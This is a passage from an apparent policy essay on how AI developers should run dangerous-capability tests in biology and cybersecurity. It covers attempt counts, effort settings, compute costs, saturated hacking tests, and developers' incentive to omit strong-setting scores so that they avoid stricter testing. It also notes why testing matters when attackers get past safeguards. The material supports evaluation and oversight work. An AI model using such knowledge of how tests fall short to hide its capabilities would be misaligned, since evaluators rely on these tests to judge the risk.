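| GPT-5.4, safety tests in the system card | Pro | Thinking | New Pro results, probably with little effect on safeguards in biology and cybersecurity |
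| GPT-5.5, simulated networks | Usually one attempt on coding benchmarks | 16 attempts | None on attempts, because OpenAI already exceeded them |

The last row shows that the rule is only a minimum. OpenAI could follow the rule on attempts and still test too weakly, because launch settings are not designed to find the limit of a dangerous ability.

Because higher effort settings sometimes lower a score, a developer should try several effort levels on a safety test and report the best result, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra's launch scores.

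ARC Prize estimated that the most expensive demonstration of o3 cost $4,560 per task. At that price, a set of 60 biology questions would cost about $274,000, which is a lot for one test but well within the €1 million budget in the Code's definition of an attacker.

A developer can check more cheaply by running the costly mode only on the questions the ordinary mode failed. Suppose the ordinary mode gets 40 of the 60 questions right and the threshold is 48. Running the costly mode on the other 20 costs about $91,000, and the developer assumes it would still get the first 40 right. If it solves fewer than eight of the 20, this run gives no sign that the costly mode would reach the threshold. The assumption can only overstate the score, so it can't hide a dangerous result, though a second run might turn out differently.

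Even this would cost too much for a system of thousands of agents, so the developer would have to run only a few of the hardest tasks or extrapolate from smaller runs.

Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 of its hacking challenges at modest settings, so repeating the test with more compute would have been pointless. The developer should spend the money on harder tasks instead, because a saturated test can't rule out a dangerous capability.

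**A model already under the strictest safeguards.** OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, its highest level, so a better hacking score can't raise the rating. Strong elicitation is still useful for testing the safeguards, because the developer needs to know what an attacker could do after getting past them. The exemption should apply field by field. Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity doesn't justify testing it less thoroughly in biology, where there is still a higher threshold.

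ARC-AGI-3's puzzles have no dangerous counterpart, and a scaffold built for them may be useless for laboratory tasks. The developer can still use the same general settings in its dangerous capability tests, including the effort level, token limit and number of parallel agents.

Methods for choosing between answers are harder to carry over from launch benchmarks to dangerous capability tests, because a computer can check a mathematical proof but not a laboratory protocol. For protocols, allowing the same number of attempts and counting any success would overstate the danger. Having a model select one answer, as in Anthropic's high-compute method, would be a fairer test. Developers would have to make judgements like this, so the rule works only if they disclose and justify them.

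### The incentive to advertise less

If developers had to run more safety tests whenever they advertised a strong setting, they could avoid the tests by leaving that setting's score out of the announcement. Customers would still get the setting, but outsiders would lose the best public evidence of what it can do. The critics of GPT-5.4 Pro could make their case only because OpenAI had published Pro scores.

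The cost of the extra tests probably wouldn't be enough to have this effect, because a leading score brings in customers and most reruns are cheap by comparison. A bad result would hurt the developer far more, because the developer might have to add safeguards or delay the release if a Pro mode crossed a threshold that the ordinary mode did not. Nathan Calvin raised a similar worry about Deep Think. OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra have no separate column for Pro, but nothing suggests that OpenAI left it out to avoid safety tests.

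Disclosure rules have a weaker form of the same problem. A developer that must reveal the highest score it obtained under any condition has less reason to try strong elicitation. The rules therefore have to start by requiring strong elicitation, and use disclosure to check that developers did it.

The EU Code mostly avoids the problem because its terms depend on what attackers could do and what users will have, not on what the developer advertises. Its one gap is methods that the developer uses only internally. This gap matters most for AI research, where the developer's own staff are most likely to use the strongest set-up. A better rule would cover the strongest settings that a developer sells, demonstrates or uses in its own work, so that the developer couldn't avoid tests by leaving a score out of an announcement.
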